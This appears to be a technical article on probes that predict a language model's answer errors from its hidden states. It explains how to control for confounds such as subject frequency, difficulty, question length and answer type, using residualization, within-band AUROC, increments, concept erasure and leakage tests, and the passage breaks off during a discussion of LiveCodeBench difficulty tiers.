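# Controlling for frequency, difficulty and question form in probes that predict a language model's errors

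## Correctness probes and the question features that also predict errors

A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activity whether the model's answer to a question is right. Researchers often call it a hallucination probe when the target is a false answer. Interest in these probes is mostly practical, because language models state wrong answers as fluently as right ones and running a probe alongside the model adds almost no computation. Developers could use a good probe to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer or hard questions to a stronger model. Researchers have built probes for trivia, mathematics, computer code and company accounts, and most perform well above chance.

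Models are right more often about famous people than about obscure ones, and more often on easy problems than on hard ones. Anyone can see much of this from the question, without looking inside the model. A probe may get its score from these same features of the question, so a high score alone does not show what the probe has detected.

### How a probe is built

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, called the hidden state, for each token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the hidden state at the last token of the prompt is computed from the whole question, before the model generates any of its answer.

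To build a probe, a researcher puts some thousands of questions to the model, grades each answer as right or wrong, and saves the hidden state $h$ at that last prompt token. A linear probe is a list of weights $w$, one for each number in the vector, and its score is the weighted sum. There are two common ways to get the weights. Logistic regression searches for the $w$ and the constant $b$ that make

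$$p(\text{right}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

match the grades as well as possible, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference of means skips the search. It averages the hidden states of the questions the model got right, averages those it got wrong, and takes the line from one average to the other as its direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

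A new question then scores high or low according to where its hidden state falls along that line.

Researchers have to test a probe on questions it was not trained on, because a probe with more weights than training examples can classify those examples perfectly by chance. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) had 444 programming tasks and hidden states of 2,560 numbers each. Di Cicco therefore compressed the vectors, penalized large weights, and averaged the results over 50 random splits, each with 80% of the tasks for training and 20% for testing. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881.

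AUROC is the usual measure of how well a probe predicts correctness. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it answered incorrectly, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy can make a useless probe look good, because a probe that always predicts "right" is 80% accurate on a model that is right 80% of the time, even though its AUROC is 0.5.

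### Before the answer and after it

A probe at the last prompt token forecasts errors, because the model has not yet written its answer. Other probes use hidden states from after the model has answered, so they are better described as detecting errors. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) calls these settings "to-be-generated" and "second-last-token", after the position each one uses.

Detecting errors usually yields higher scores than forecasting them. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) trained both kinds of probe on three models answering numerical questions about company filings. The forecasts had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.72 and the detectors 0.73 to 0.79, and the detector scored 0.06 to 0.10 higher in every pairing of model and dataset. The gain seems to grow over the course of the answer. On exam questions that need several steps, *DRIFT* (2026) reports an AUROC 0.049 higher with the whole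 answer than with only its first 5%.

But a detector's extra accuracy can come from the answer's text. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that the task becomes partly reading comprehension once the answer is visible. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found a class of cases in which the probe's prediction barely changed when the model was run on its answer without the question. Forecasts made before the model answers are therefore a cleaner test of what it has stored.

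(They are only clean if the answer really is still to come. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, worked with a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and at first cut the text at the final-answer line. A later audit found that 871 of 1,557 answers, or 56%, had already stated the correct conclusion above the cut.)

### The standard example

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tests a very simple forecasting probe, which uses a difference of means at one layer and the last prompt token. The probe was run on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It was trained on TriviaQA, a large public set of trivia questions, 10,000 of which were set aside just to choose the layer. AUROC was poor in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network.

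They then tested the trivia-trained direction, without retraining, on five other question sets: which country a city is in, the birth year of a notable person, which country won an Olympic gold medal, simple arithmetic, and GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. For comparison, they trained logistic regression classifiers and boosted decision trees, which can pick up non-linear patterns, to predict whether the answering model will be right without using its hidden states. The only input to these classifiers was an embedding of the question, a vector that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. The ranges below are across the six answering models.

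| Test set | Probe on hidden states | Question text, logistic regression | Question text, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held-out questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.83–0.90 |
| Notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.61–0.67 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.38–0.51 |
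| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.53–0.56 |

On trivia, where all three predictors were trained, the boosted trees, which use only the question text, beat the probe for all six models, by 0.03 to 0.11. The main text of *No Answer Needed* compares the probe only with the logistic regression, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. So a predictor with no access to the model could, at least in principle, achieve most of what the probe achieves on trivia.

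On unfamiliar question sets, the order mostly reverses. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was. The probe beats the best of these alternatives by 6 to 12 points on notable people and by 7 to 22 on cities. However, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's stated confidence did better than the probe on arithmetic (0.913 against 0.835), and for Qwen 2.5 7B, predictions from the question text did better on medals. The researchers nonetheless conclude that the hidden states hold a transferable signal of the model's own competence that the wording of the question lacks.

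That conclusion may be right, but transfer is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Transfer is evidence against shortcuts specific to TriviaQA, but much weaker evidence against a feature that all the factual sets share, such as fame. Cities and people vary in how famous they are, just as trivia does. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein got the highest probe scores. The authors take this as a sign that the direction tracks confidence, but a probe that detected only how well known a person is would also give these two the highest scores.

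The failure on GSM8K is a failure to transfer from trivia to mathematics, since hidden states do carry information about success on mathematics problems. The prompt asked for the final number with no written working, and the models got only 11% to 44% of the problems right, so the grades mostly record whether a model can solve a word problem without writing out the steps. A direction trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction. Other probes trained on mathematics can do better still. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.85, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, depending on the model and on how it generates its answers. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) fitted separate probes on 16 datasets and found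 that most of the resulting directions were largely unrelated, but that those from different sets of mathematics word problems worked on each other's questions.

### What the question gives away

Four features of a question come up again and again as rival explanations for a probe's success.

Pretraining frequency is how often an entity or fact occurs in the text a model was trained on. A model has more chances to learn a fact that appears thousands of times than one that appears twice, which is why Luo and colleagues use an entity's popularity as one marker of the limits of a model's knowledge.

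Human-rated difficulty predicts a model's errors because much of what makes a problem hard for people, such as a long chain of steps, also makes it hard for the model. Kirin compares this to a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever a problem is hard and is often right without watching the student.

Question length helps predict errors because longer questions tend to contain more conditions to satisfy and more chances to make a mistake. In Di Cicco's programming tasks, the number of tokens in the prompt alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.657.

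A model's chance of guessing correctly depends on the answer type. Seo and colleagues point out that a blind guess is right about half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on an open-ended one.

A feature of this kind is a confound if it predicts correctness and the hidden states encode it. The second condition is easy to meet because hidden states summarize the text so far, and even a randomly computed summary retains much of the information. Wang trained the same sort of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.625 by exploiting surface features of the text. At least for that experiment, the sensible baseline is nearer 0.63 than 0.5.

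Seo and colleagues distinguish question-side information from model-side information. Question-side information can be known from the question alone, without access to the model that answers it, such as the subject area, the answer type and how hard people find the question. Model-side information is specific to the answering model, above all whether it has stored the relevant fact. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Masked by Consensus*, using the words "public" and "private". A hidden state contains both kinds of information, and a probe trained to predict correctness will use whichever helps.

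Researchers can measure how well question-side information alone predicts a model's errors. Seo and colleagues took a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to hold much knowledge, and trained a classifier on its vectors to predict the errors of Llama 3 8B, a model several hundred times larger. The AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 over six datasets. The classifier's only information about Llama came from the grades used for training.

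### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 about common subjects and 100 about rare ones. It gets 80 of the questions about common subjects right and 30 of those about rare subjects. Now suppose a probe detects only whether the subject is common or rare, and gives every question about a common subject a score of 1 and every other question a 0.

The 110 correct answers and 90 incorrect ones form 110 × 90 = 9,900 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the correct answer has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise.

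| Correct answer is about | Incorrect answer is about | Pairs | Credit per pair | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a common subject | a rare subject | 80 × 70 = 5,600 | 1 | 5,600 |
| a common subject | a common subject | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | ½ | 800 |
| a rare subject | a rare subject | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | ½ | 1,050 |
| a rare subject | a common subject | 30 × 20 = 600 | 0 | 0 |

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{5{,}600 + 800 + 1{,}050}{9{,}900} = \frac{7{,}450}{9{,}900} \approx 0.75$$

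An AUROC of 0.75 would be respectable for a real probe on trivia, but this probe beats chance only on the 6,200 pairs that set a common question against a rare one. All 100 common questions have the same score, so each of their 1,600 pairs is a tie and the AUROC is 800 / 1,600 = 0.50. The rare questions also tie, giving 1,050 / 2,100 = 0.50. Within either band, the probe cannot tell which questions the model will get right. A probe that detected whether the model had stored each particular fact would score above 0.50 within the bands as well. The pooled AUROC does not distinguish between these two kinds of probe.

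To measure how much of a probe's accuracy remains after accounting for the question features, researchers can compare questions within bands, as here. They can also check whether hidden states improve a prediction that already uses the features, or residualize, which means subtracting what a regression on the features predicts and keeping the rest.

The figure that remains after controlling for frequency may be too high or too low. The example has perfect labels for common and rare, but real studies seldom do. They use proxies such as a subject's Wikipedia page views, which leave part of the confound in place wherever they are wrong. Frequency is also one of the reasons a model has stored a fact, so a control that removes everything related to frequency may remove some information about what the model knows.

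## How residualizing works and what each version measures

Researchers use "controlling for frequency" to mean at least four different calculations, all based on the same algebra. These calculations can give different results on the same probe, and sometimes differ on whether any accuracy remains.

### The algebra

Put the confounds into a matrix $Z$, with one row per question and one column per confound (log frequency, length and so on), plus a column of ones for the constant. To residualize a variable $x$, such as a probe's score, regress it on $Z$ by least squares and subtract the fitted values:

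$$\tilde{x} = x - Z(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top x = Mx$$

The matrix $M$ depends only on the confounds, so the same $M$ residualizes any variable. The residual $\tilde{x}$ has zero correlation with every confound. A regression on the confounds predicts each confound perfectly, so $MZ = 0$.

Now let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and regress it on the score and the confounds together:

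$$y = \beta x + Z\gamma + e$$

By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, regressing $\tilde{y}$ on $\tilde{x}$ alone gives the same $\beta$. The proof in *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) multiplies both sides by $M$. This removes $Z\gamma$ but leaves the error $e$ unchanged, because least squares has already made $e$ uncorrelated with the confounds. The result is $\tilde{y} = \beta\tilde{x} + e$. Since $e$ is also uncorrelated with $\tilde{x}$, $\beta$ is the least-squares coefficient of this shorter regression too.

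Statisticians have known this since 1907. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) stresses that it is pure linear algebra and needs no assumptions about how the data arose. So it holds just as well when $Z$ omits the most important confound, or when the true relationship is a curve, and it offers no protection against either. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that residualizing $x$ is crucial but residualizing $y$ is not, since $\beta$ comes out the same either way. (The correlation does not come out the same, so a partial correlation needs both.)

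The theorem applies to least-squares coefficients. It doesn't cover logistic regression, which most correctness probes use, or AUROC, which researchers use to judge them. For these probes, residualizing first gives different results from including the confounds in the model.

### Four procedures under one name

One option is to residualize the hidden states. The researcher regresses each of the 4,096 dimensions on the confounds, keeps the residuals and trains a new probe on them. The new probe's AUROC measures how well a probe can predict correctness from the hidden states after removing the part that the confounds linearly predict. This tests the hidden states rather than the original probe, since the new probe may have quite different weights.

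To test a particular probe, the researcher keeps the probe unchanged and residualizes its score. The correlation between the residualized score and residualized correctness is the partial correlation, which measures whether the probe tracks correctness beyond what the confounds predict linearly. The rank-based version replaces the scores and the confounds with their ranks before the regression. Raw and logarithmic frequency then give the same result because they have the same ranks, but the relationship between the ranks can still be curved.

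The increment is the difference in AUROC, on held-out questions, between a model fitted to the confounds plus the hidden states and a model fitted to the confounds alone. It measures how much the hidden states improve error prediction when the confounds are already known.

The last version computes AUROC within bands, or strata. The researcher groups questions with similar values of the confound and compares right answers only with wrong answers from the same group. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) average the groups' AUROCs, weighting each by its number of right-wrong pairs. If the confound is continuous, the researcher can model how the score's distribution changes with it instead of using bands, which gives a separate AUROC at each value of the confound. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* gives the formulas.

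People often confuse AUROC within bands with the increment. The medical paper *The effect of host factors on discriminatory performance of a transcriptomic signature* explains the difference, noting that a score combining a test with a covariate may perform well even when the test is poor, if the covariate is a good classifier. A high AUROC for "confounds plus hidden states" is therefore evidence that the hidden states help only if it exceeds the AUROC for confounds alone.

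### The same data, four ways

In the worked example above, half of the 200 questions are about common subjects and half are about rare ones. Suppose the hidden state holds two numbers. The first records whether the subject is common. The second is a "memory signal" that is on for 80% of the questions the model gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, whether the subject is common or rare.

| Subject | Memory signal | Right | Wrong | Share right |
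|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | on | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| rare | on | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| common | off | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| rare | off | 6 | 56 | 10% |

A logistic regression probe on both numbers ranks the questions in the order of the table, and its AUROC is 0.88. The AUROC of subject frequency alone is 0.75, as before. The four procedures then give:

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Residualize the hidden states, train a new linear probe | AUROC 0.72 |
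| Partial correlation of the probe's log-odds with correctness | 0.54 |
| Increment over frequency alone | 0.88 − 0.75 = 0.13 |
| AUROC of the probe within bands | 0.80 |

The 0.13 and the 0.80 both measure the same memory signal, but a reader who saw only the 0.13 might think it weak, and one who saw only the 0.80 would think it strong.

The gap between 0.72 and 0.80 is the most surprising, because both are AUROCs from which the researcher has supposedly taken frequency out. Residualizing subtracts each band's average. The signal is on for 68 of the common questions and 38 of the rare ones, so "on" becomes 0.32 for a common subject and 0.62 for a rare one. The new probe therefore ranks a rare question with the signal on above a common question with the signal on, although the model gets 94% of the common ones right and only 63% of the rare ones. Within each band the order is still perfectly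 sensible. The damage is all in pairs that set a common question against a rare one. He and colleagues give the exact relation for any fixed score:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = c\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{across}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{within}})$$

Here $c$ is the share of pairs that cross bands. In the example, $c$ is 0.63 and the AUROC across bands is 0.67, which accounts for the whole 0.08 shortfall.

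The procedures can also lead to different conclusions about whether any signal remains. The original probe from the worked example, which scored only 0.50 within bands, has no residual, so there is nothing to correlate. But residualizing the hidden states and retraining gives 0.72, and the increment is still 0.13, because the hidden states contain a good memory signal that this probe doesn't use.

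The right procedure depends on the claim. AUROC within bands is the most direct evidence that a given probe detects what the model knows, while the increment is the most direct evidence that hidden states are useful in practice. A pooled AUROC on residualized hidden states is the hardest of these figures to interpret, because it mixes real information with the effect of reshuffling pairs across bands.

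### AUROC does not divide into shares

If residualizing lowers a probe's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.84, it does not follow that frequency accounted for 4 points of the probe's performance and that the other 34 points above chance are genuine.

In the example, frequency alone scores 25 points above chance and the memory signal alone scores 30 points above. Together they score 38 points above chance rather than 55, because both put many of the same pairs in the right order. Removing frequency from the full probe lowers the score by 8 points, since the memory signal alone scores 0.80. Removing the memory signal lowers it by 13. Neither drop is a share of the probe's performance, and removing a confound that predicts errors well can lower the score very little. For example, a drop of 4 points is compatible with a confound that scores 0.75 or more alone.

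The size of an increment also depends on the baseline. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, note that a statistically significant predictor often barely moves the AUROC, especially when the baseline is already high. Percentage gains are even harder to interpret because they vary with the measure used. In an example from *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, a new medical marker raises AUROC from 0.822 to 0.841, a gain of 2.3%. The same marker raises the Gini index (2 × AUROC − 1) by 6.1% and a rescaled measure of squared error by 12.4%.

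Researchers who want parts that add up to the total can use deviance, a measure of misfit based on the log-likelihood of a logistic regression. *Radiomics side experiments and DAFIT approach in identifying pulmonary hypertension* fits three regressions (confound only, model prediction only, both) to calculate how much of the deviance each predictor uniquely explains and how much they share. On the 200 questions, frequency and the memory signal together explain about 40% of the deviance. The memory signal uniquely explains 21 percentage points, frequency uniquely explains 13, and the remaining 6 or so are shared. These are shares of deviance and cannot be converted to points of AUROC.

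The DeLong test, a common way to compare two AUROCs, assumes that their difference is roughly normally distributed. But the difference is heavily skewed when one model is the other plus a useless predictor. Enserro and Miller found in simulations that confidence intervals based on the normal distribution work only when the added predictor is strong. They recommend percentile intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and recomputes the difference each time.

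### Where the regression goes wrong

The coefficients of the confound regression are part of the model, so researchers should estimate them on the training questions and apply them unchanged to the test questions. If they fit the regression to all the questions, the test questions help determine the features the probe is tested on. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compared the two approaches on brain scans, predicting a person's sex while controlling for brain size and age. Fitting the regression within the training folds gave estimates closer to performance on new data, but it leaves the test residuals only approximately free of the confounds.

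Residualizing with a linear regression removes only the linear effect of the control variable. For example, if five subjects appear 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 times in the training text, and a hidden-state dimension equals the base-10 logarithm of that count (1 to 5), regressing the dimension on the raw count removes 58% of its variance. The residuals are −1.39, −0.39, 0.58, 1.34 and −0.14, so the "frequency-free" dimension still rises steadily with frequency over the first four subjects. Regressing on log frequency would have removed all the variance. The logarithm is not always the right form, so adding squared terms or a flexible curve such as a spline is safer.

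Interactions cause a similar problem. If long questions are harder in mathematics but not in trivia, separate columns for length and subject remove one average slope for length, which is too small for mathematics and too large for trivia. Adding a column for the product of length and subject fixes this. For brain scans, *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* added age squared, sex times age and sex times age squared to its confounds.

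A categorical confound such as question form needs a 0/1 column for every category but one. Coding yes-or-no questions as 1, multiple choice as 2 and open questions as 3 in a single column would force the predicted value for multiple choice to be exactly halfway between the other two. If the 0/1 columns are the only confounds in the regression, residualizing subtracts each category's mean. It doesn't remove differences in spread between categories, and if a category has only one training question, that question's residual is exactly zero.

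Correlated confounds are not a serious problem if they all go into one regression. Length and difficulty may be so closely related that their separate coefficients are meaningless, but $M$ depends only on what the columns can jointly predict, which is stable. Residualizing on length and then residualizing the result on difficulty is a mistake, because the second step generally reintroduces some correlation with length. There is also no unique way to divide a fall in accuracy between length and difficulty.

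The increment avoids some of these problems because a flexible model can learn nonlinear effects and interactions. But it assumes that the relationship between features and correctness in the training questions also holds wherever the probe will be used. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* warns that models with confounds among their predictors may run into problems when the distribution of those predictors changes.

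### Confound leakage

Removing a confound can raise a classifier's accuracy, even though we would expect accuracy to fall or stay the same. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Confound-leakage*. They regressed the confound out of each feature linearly, as is standard, and then trained a nonlinear classifier on the residuals.

The worst-case test used the target itself as the confound. Removing everything linearly related to the target from a feature should make that feature useless for predicting the target. On bank data used to predict which customers would open a term deposit, however, a small decision tree had an AUROC of 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 on the residualized ones. The residualized features were almost identical to the originals, with a median correlation of 0.99.

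To test whether the regression might have removed noise and revealed a real pattern, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature across customers before removing confounds, which destroys any real pattern. The tree then scored 0.48 without confound removal and 0.99 with it, so the information could only have come from the removal step.

In the 200 questions above, the memory signal began with two values, on and off. After residualizing, it has four, which are 0.32 and −0.68 for common subjects and 0.62 and −0.38 for rare ones. Each value occurs in only one group, so the residuals still show exactly which subjects are common. A linear probe cannot use this information and has an AUROC of 0.72, but a decision tree can, and its AUROC on the same residuals goes back up to 0.88.

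Leakage is the most obvious risk for features with only a few possible values, but it can also occur with continuous features that are skewed or have two peaks. Subtracting a mean can shift one group's values into a gap in the other group's values, which lets a nonlinear classifier tell the groups apart. In the simulations, leakage also grew with the number of features, which matters for hidden states with thousands of dimensions.

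On ten public datasets, treating the target itself as a confound and removing it raised the performance of random forests on seven datasets, decision trees on eight, small neural networks on seven and a nonlinear support vector machine on five. Linear models lost accuracy, as expected. With simulated confounds whose correlation with the target was between 0.2 and 0.8, the researchers still saw signs of leakage on five of the ten datasets.

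The clinical example is more worrying because its confounds were ordinary. A random forest used 6,016 speech features from 126 people to distinguish those with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from controls, with an AUROC of 0.71. The AUROC rose to 0.86 after the researchers regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score. Regressing out only the depression score gave 0.91, and still gave 0.84 when the features were shuffled. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) report the same problem. Their random forest predicted test performance from 264 speech features better after they regressed out the confounds than before.

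He and colleagues found a related effect in vectors computed from chest X-rays, where the sensitive fact was whether the patient had a chest tube. Subtracting the average difference between patients with and without a tube made it easier for a neural network to detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, raising AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142.

Most correctness probes are linear, and Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage with linear models, although they do not rule it out. The concern is greater when a researcher residualizes the hidden states linearly and then, as a natural next step, tries boosted trees or a neural network to see whether "nonlinear" knowledge remains.

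### Other methods and what they assume

**Conditional probing.** Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, start from a flaw in the usual comparison, which subtracts a baseline's performance from the probe's:

$$\text{Perf}(h) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state and $B$ the baseline. If $h$ contains only what $B$ lacks, the difference can be negative even though $h$ is informative. They propose giving the baseline to both probes:

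$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

This increment can be computed with any baseline and any measure of performance. With log loss, it estimates how much information $h$ adds to $B$ that the chosen family of probes can use. In ELMo, an early language model, the plain difference for predicting parts of speech was 0.20 bits at the first layer above the word embeddings and 0.16 at the second. The conditional version gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline between layers was a loss of information that the word itself already supplied.

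*No Answer Needed* compares classifiers that use text with classifiers that use hidden states. The text classifiers did better on trivia, but no classifier used both, so the figures don't show whether the hidden states add anything to the text.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, points out that the size of a gain also depends on how far the baseline is below the best achievable score. Garg trained small transformers on a statistical task where that best score was known exactly. When the data changed, the conditional gain for one quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31 of variance explained, but the gap between the baseline and the best achievable score also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model recovered 95% of the gap both times, so the smaller gain was not evidence of a worse representation. Rescaling the gains of correctness probes in the same way would help, but their best achievable score is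 usually unknown.

**Linear concept erasure.** *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest edit to a set of vectors that stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept. For a concept with categories, such as common and rare, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every category has the same average vector, which is equivalent to the vectors having zero covariance with the category labels. If the labels are available for every item, residualizing every dimension by least squares is the smallest edit that achieves zero covariance. The usual form of LEACE instead learns a fixed projection, which can be applied to a new question's hidden state without knowing the question's frequency.

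LEACE guarantees that linear classifiers can't detect the erased variable in the data used to fit the projection. In He and colleagues' X-rays, a linear probe for chest tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data after LEACE, but a nonlinear probe that was also given the diagnosis still detected the tube in new patients, with an AUROC of 0.771 within diagnoses. Erasing the tube also weakened the linear probe for the diagnosis, which is strongly associated with having a tube. That probe's score fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and 73% of the loss came from pairs comparing a patient with a tube to one without. Erasing frequency could lower a correctness probe's accuracy in the same way, and most of the loss might not reflect how well the probe works among equally common subjects.

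Every linear eraser also has a limit. He and colleagues prove that when the concept and the target are associated, and linear classifiers can't detect the concept across all items but can still predict the target, they must be able to detect the concept among items with the same target value. So if frequency is associated with correctness, hidden states that still linearly predict correctness after frequency is erased must contain linear information about frequency among the right answers, the wrong answers or both.

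**Double machine learning** follows the logic of Frisch-Waugh-Lovell but uses flexible models instead of linear regressions to remove the confounds. One model predicts correctness from the confounds and another predicts the probe's score from them, each on questions it was not trained on. The researcher then regresses the correctness residuals on the score residuals. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes a close relative, the double lasso, for cases with too many controls for ordinary least squares. The coefficient is meaningful if the list of confounds is complete, the score has the same effect on correctness at every value of the confounds, and both models predict well. Because it is a slope, not an AUROC, it is better for testing whether any association remains than for describing how useful the probe is.

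**Tests of conditional independence.** When the confounds are continuous, a useful test of whether hidden states and correctness are still related once the confounds are fixed must make assumptions about how these variables are distributed. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that without such assumptions, a test that raises false alarms at most 5% of the time whenever no relationship remains also detects a real relationship at most 5% of the time, however many questions there are.

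Intuitively, the theorem holds because no two questions have exactly the same frequency, so one can only compare questions with similar frequencies. Without assumptions, the relationship could change arbitrarily fast between two neighbouring values. The theorem does not apply to confounds with a few distinct values, such as answer type, because one can test within each value and combine the results. Cutting frequency into bands controls only for the band, and frequency still varies within each one.

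Shah and Peters also give an example in which the standard recipe fails. Let $X = Z N_X$ and $Y = Z N_Y$, where $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are independent noise. $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$, and their averages do not depend on $Z$, so even a perfect regression on $Z$ leaves both unchanged. But both residuals are large when $Z$ is large, so a general test for dependence between them gives a false positive.

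They suggest testing only whether the residuals have zero covariance. That test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$. With 10,000 questions and standardized variables, root mean squared errors of about 0.1 in each regression would be borderline. The test also misses relationships that leave the average covariance at zero. Still, it is much easier to judge whether two regressions fit well than whether an assumption about an entire joint distribution is true.

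### A recommended procedure

1. List the confounds before looking at any probe results, and decide what form each will take, such as log frequency with a squared term, or one column per answer type.

2. Split the questions so that all questions about one subject are on the same side, as He and colleagues did with patients. Fit every regression, scaling step and probe on the training side only.

3. Predict correctness from the confounds alone, with both logistic regression and boosted trees, and keep whichever does better on a validation set. A weak baseline here makes everything after it look too good.

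4. Train the probe on the unmodified hidden states and report its pooled AUROC.

5. Add the probe's score to the confounds-only model as one extra column and report the increment, in log loss as well as AUROC, with a percentile bootstrap interval. To train this combined model, use scores from probes that did not see the question in training. (Adding all 4,096 dimensions next to three or four confounds is riskier, because a penalty on large weights can suppress the confounds.)

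6. Compute the probe's AUROC within bands. With several confounds, form the bands from the confounds-only model's predicted chance of a right answer. Make them narrower until the result stops moving, and report each band with its number of right-wrong pairs.

7. If the claim is about the hidden states and not one particular probe, residualize them, train a new linear probe and compute its AUROC within the same bands.

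8. Before using a nonlinear probe on residualized hidden states, shuffle each dimension across questions, residualize again and retrain. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 means that the confound has leaked. A result near 0.5 is reassuring but not conclusive, since Hamdan and colleagues had a case of leakage that appeared only when they shuffled within each value of the confound.

9. Repeat steps 3 to 7 with other reasonable forms of the confounds and report the range. If the increment disappears when a spline replaces the straight line for log frequency, the probe was probably detecting the curve.

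## Question length, answer type and subject domain

Question length, answer type and subject domain are the easiest confounds to control for, because a researcher can read them from the question with little error. A token count is exact, and many datasets label each question's type and domain. If a probe still predicts errors after these controls, poor measurement of the confounds is not the only reason.

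### Removing prompt length from a code probe

Di Cicco's study of programming tasks is the cleanest case of residualizing a correctness probe. It uses Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, to answer 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from competitive programming sites and checks each program by running it on test cases. The model's first program passed on 178 tasks (40.1%).

In each of the 50 random splits, Di Cicco regressed every dimension of the hidden state on the number of prompt tokens, using only the training tasks, and trained a new probe on the residuals. Di Cicco also chose the layer, from the last eight, using only the training tasks.

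| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Raw hidden states | 0.881 |
| Hidden states residualized on prompt length | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone, logistic regression | 0.657 |
| Prompt length alone, best of three nonlinear models | 0.657 |

(An earlier version of the paper gives 0.931 for the raw probe and about 0.754 for length. In that version the model passed only 15.8% of the tasks at the first attempt, so the grades themselves have changed.)

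Linear residualizing can leave nonlinear traces of length in the hidden states, but the nonlinear models show that the probe is not just detecting length. If no function of length predicts correctness much better than 0.657, those traces alone cannot produce a score of 0.842.

Di Cicco also treats the 19-point difference between 0.842 and 0.657 as a lower bound on what the hidden states add to length. That is harder to defend, because subtracting one AUROC from another doesn't measure what one predictor adds to the other, and none of the predictors combined length with the hidden states. The amount they add is still unknown, although it is presumably large.

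### What is left once length is gone

Di Cicco describes residualizing as a measure of how much of a signal is "genuinely its own", which is too strong because the regression removed only one variable. The residuals still contain anything else a reader could learn from the prompt.

Difficulty is the most serious omission. The tasks span LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard tiers, and the tier was not in the regression. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, gives enough detail to estimate how much the tier matters. The full benchmark in that study has 322 easy, 383 medium and 350 hard tasks, with tiers based on the programming sites' own ratings. Klassert collected ten answers per task from each of four models and kept a subset of the programs from two of them, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B, for a line-by-line analysis. About 24% of the Qwen3-Coder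 subset was wrong, going by the token counts. Taking Klassert's percentages as shares of programs, the tiers in that subset work out as follows:

| Tier | Share of wrong programs | Share of right programs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11% | 53% | 6% |
| Medium | 47% | 37% | 28% |
| Hard | 42% | 9% | 58% |

In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect program, the correct one comes from an easier tier about 63% of the time, and both come from the same tier about 27% of the time. A predictor that used only the tier would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.63 + 0.27/2 ≈ 0.77. The true figure may be higher, because Klassert had already dropped the incorrect programs that a second model failed to repair, and many of those were probably attempts at hard tasks. Three coarse labels seem to predict failure much better than an exact token count does, although Di Cicco tested a different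 model from Qwen3-Coder.

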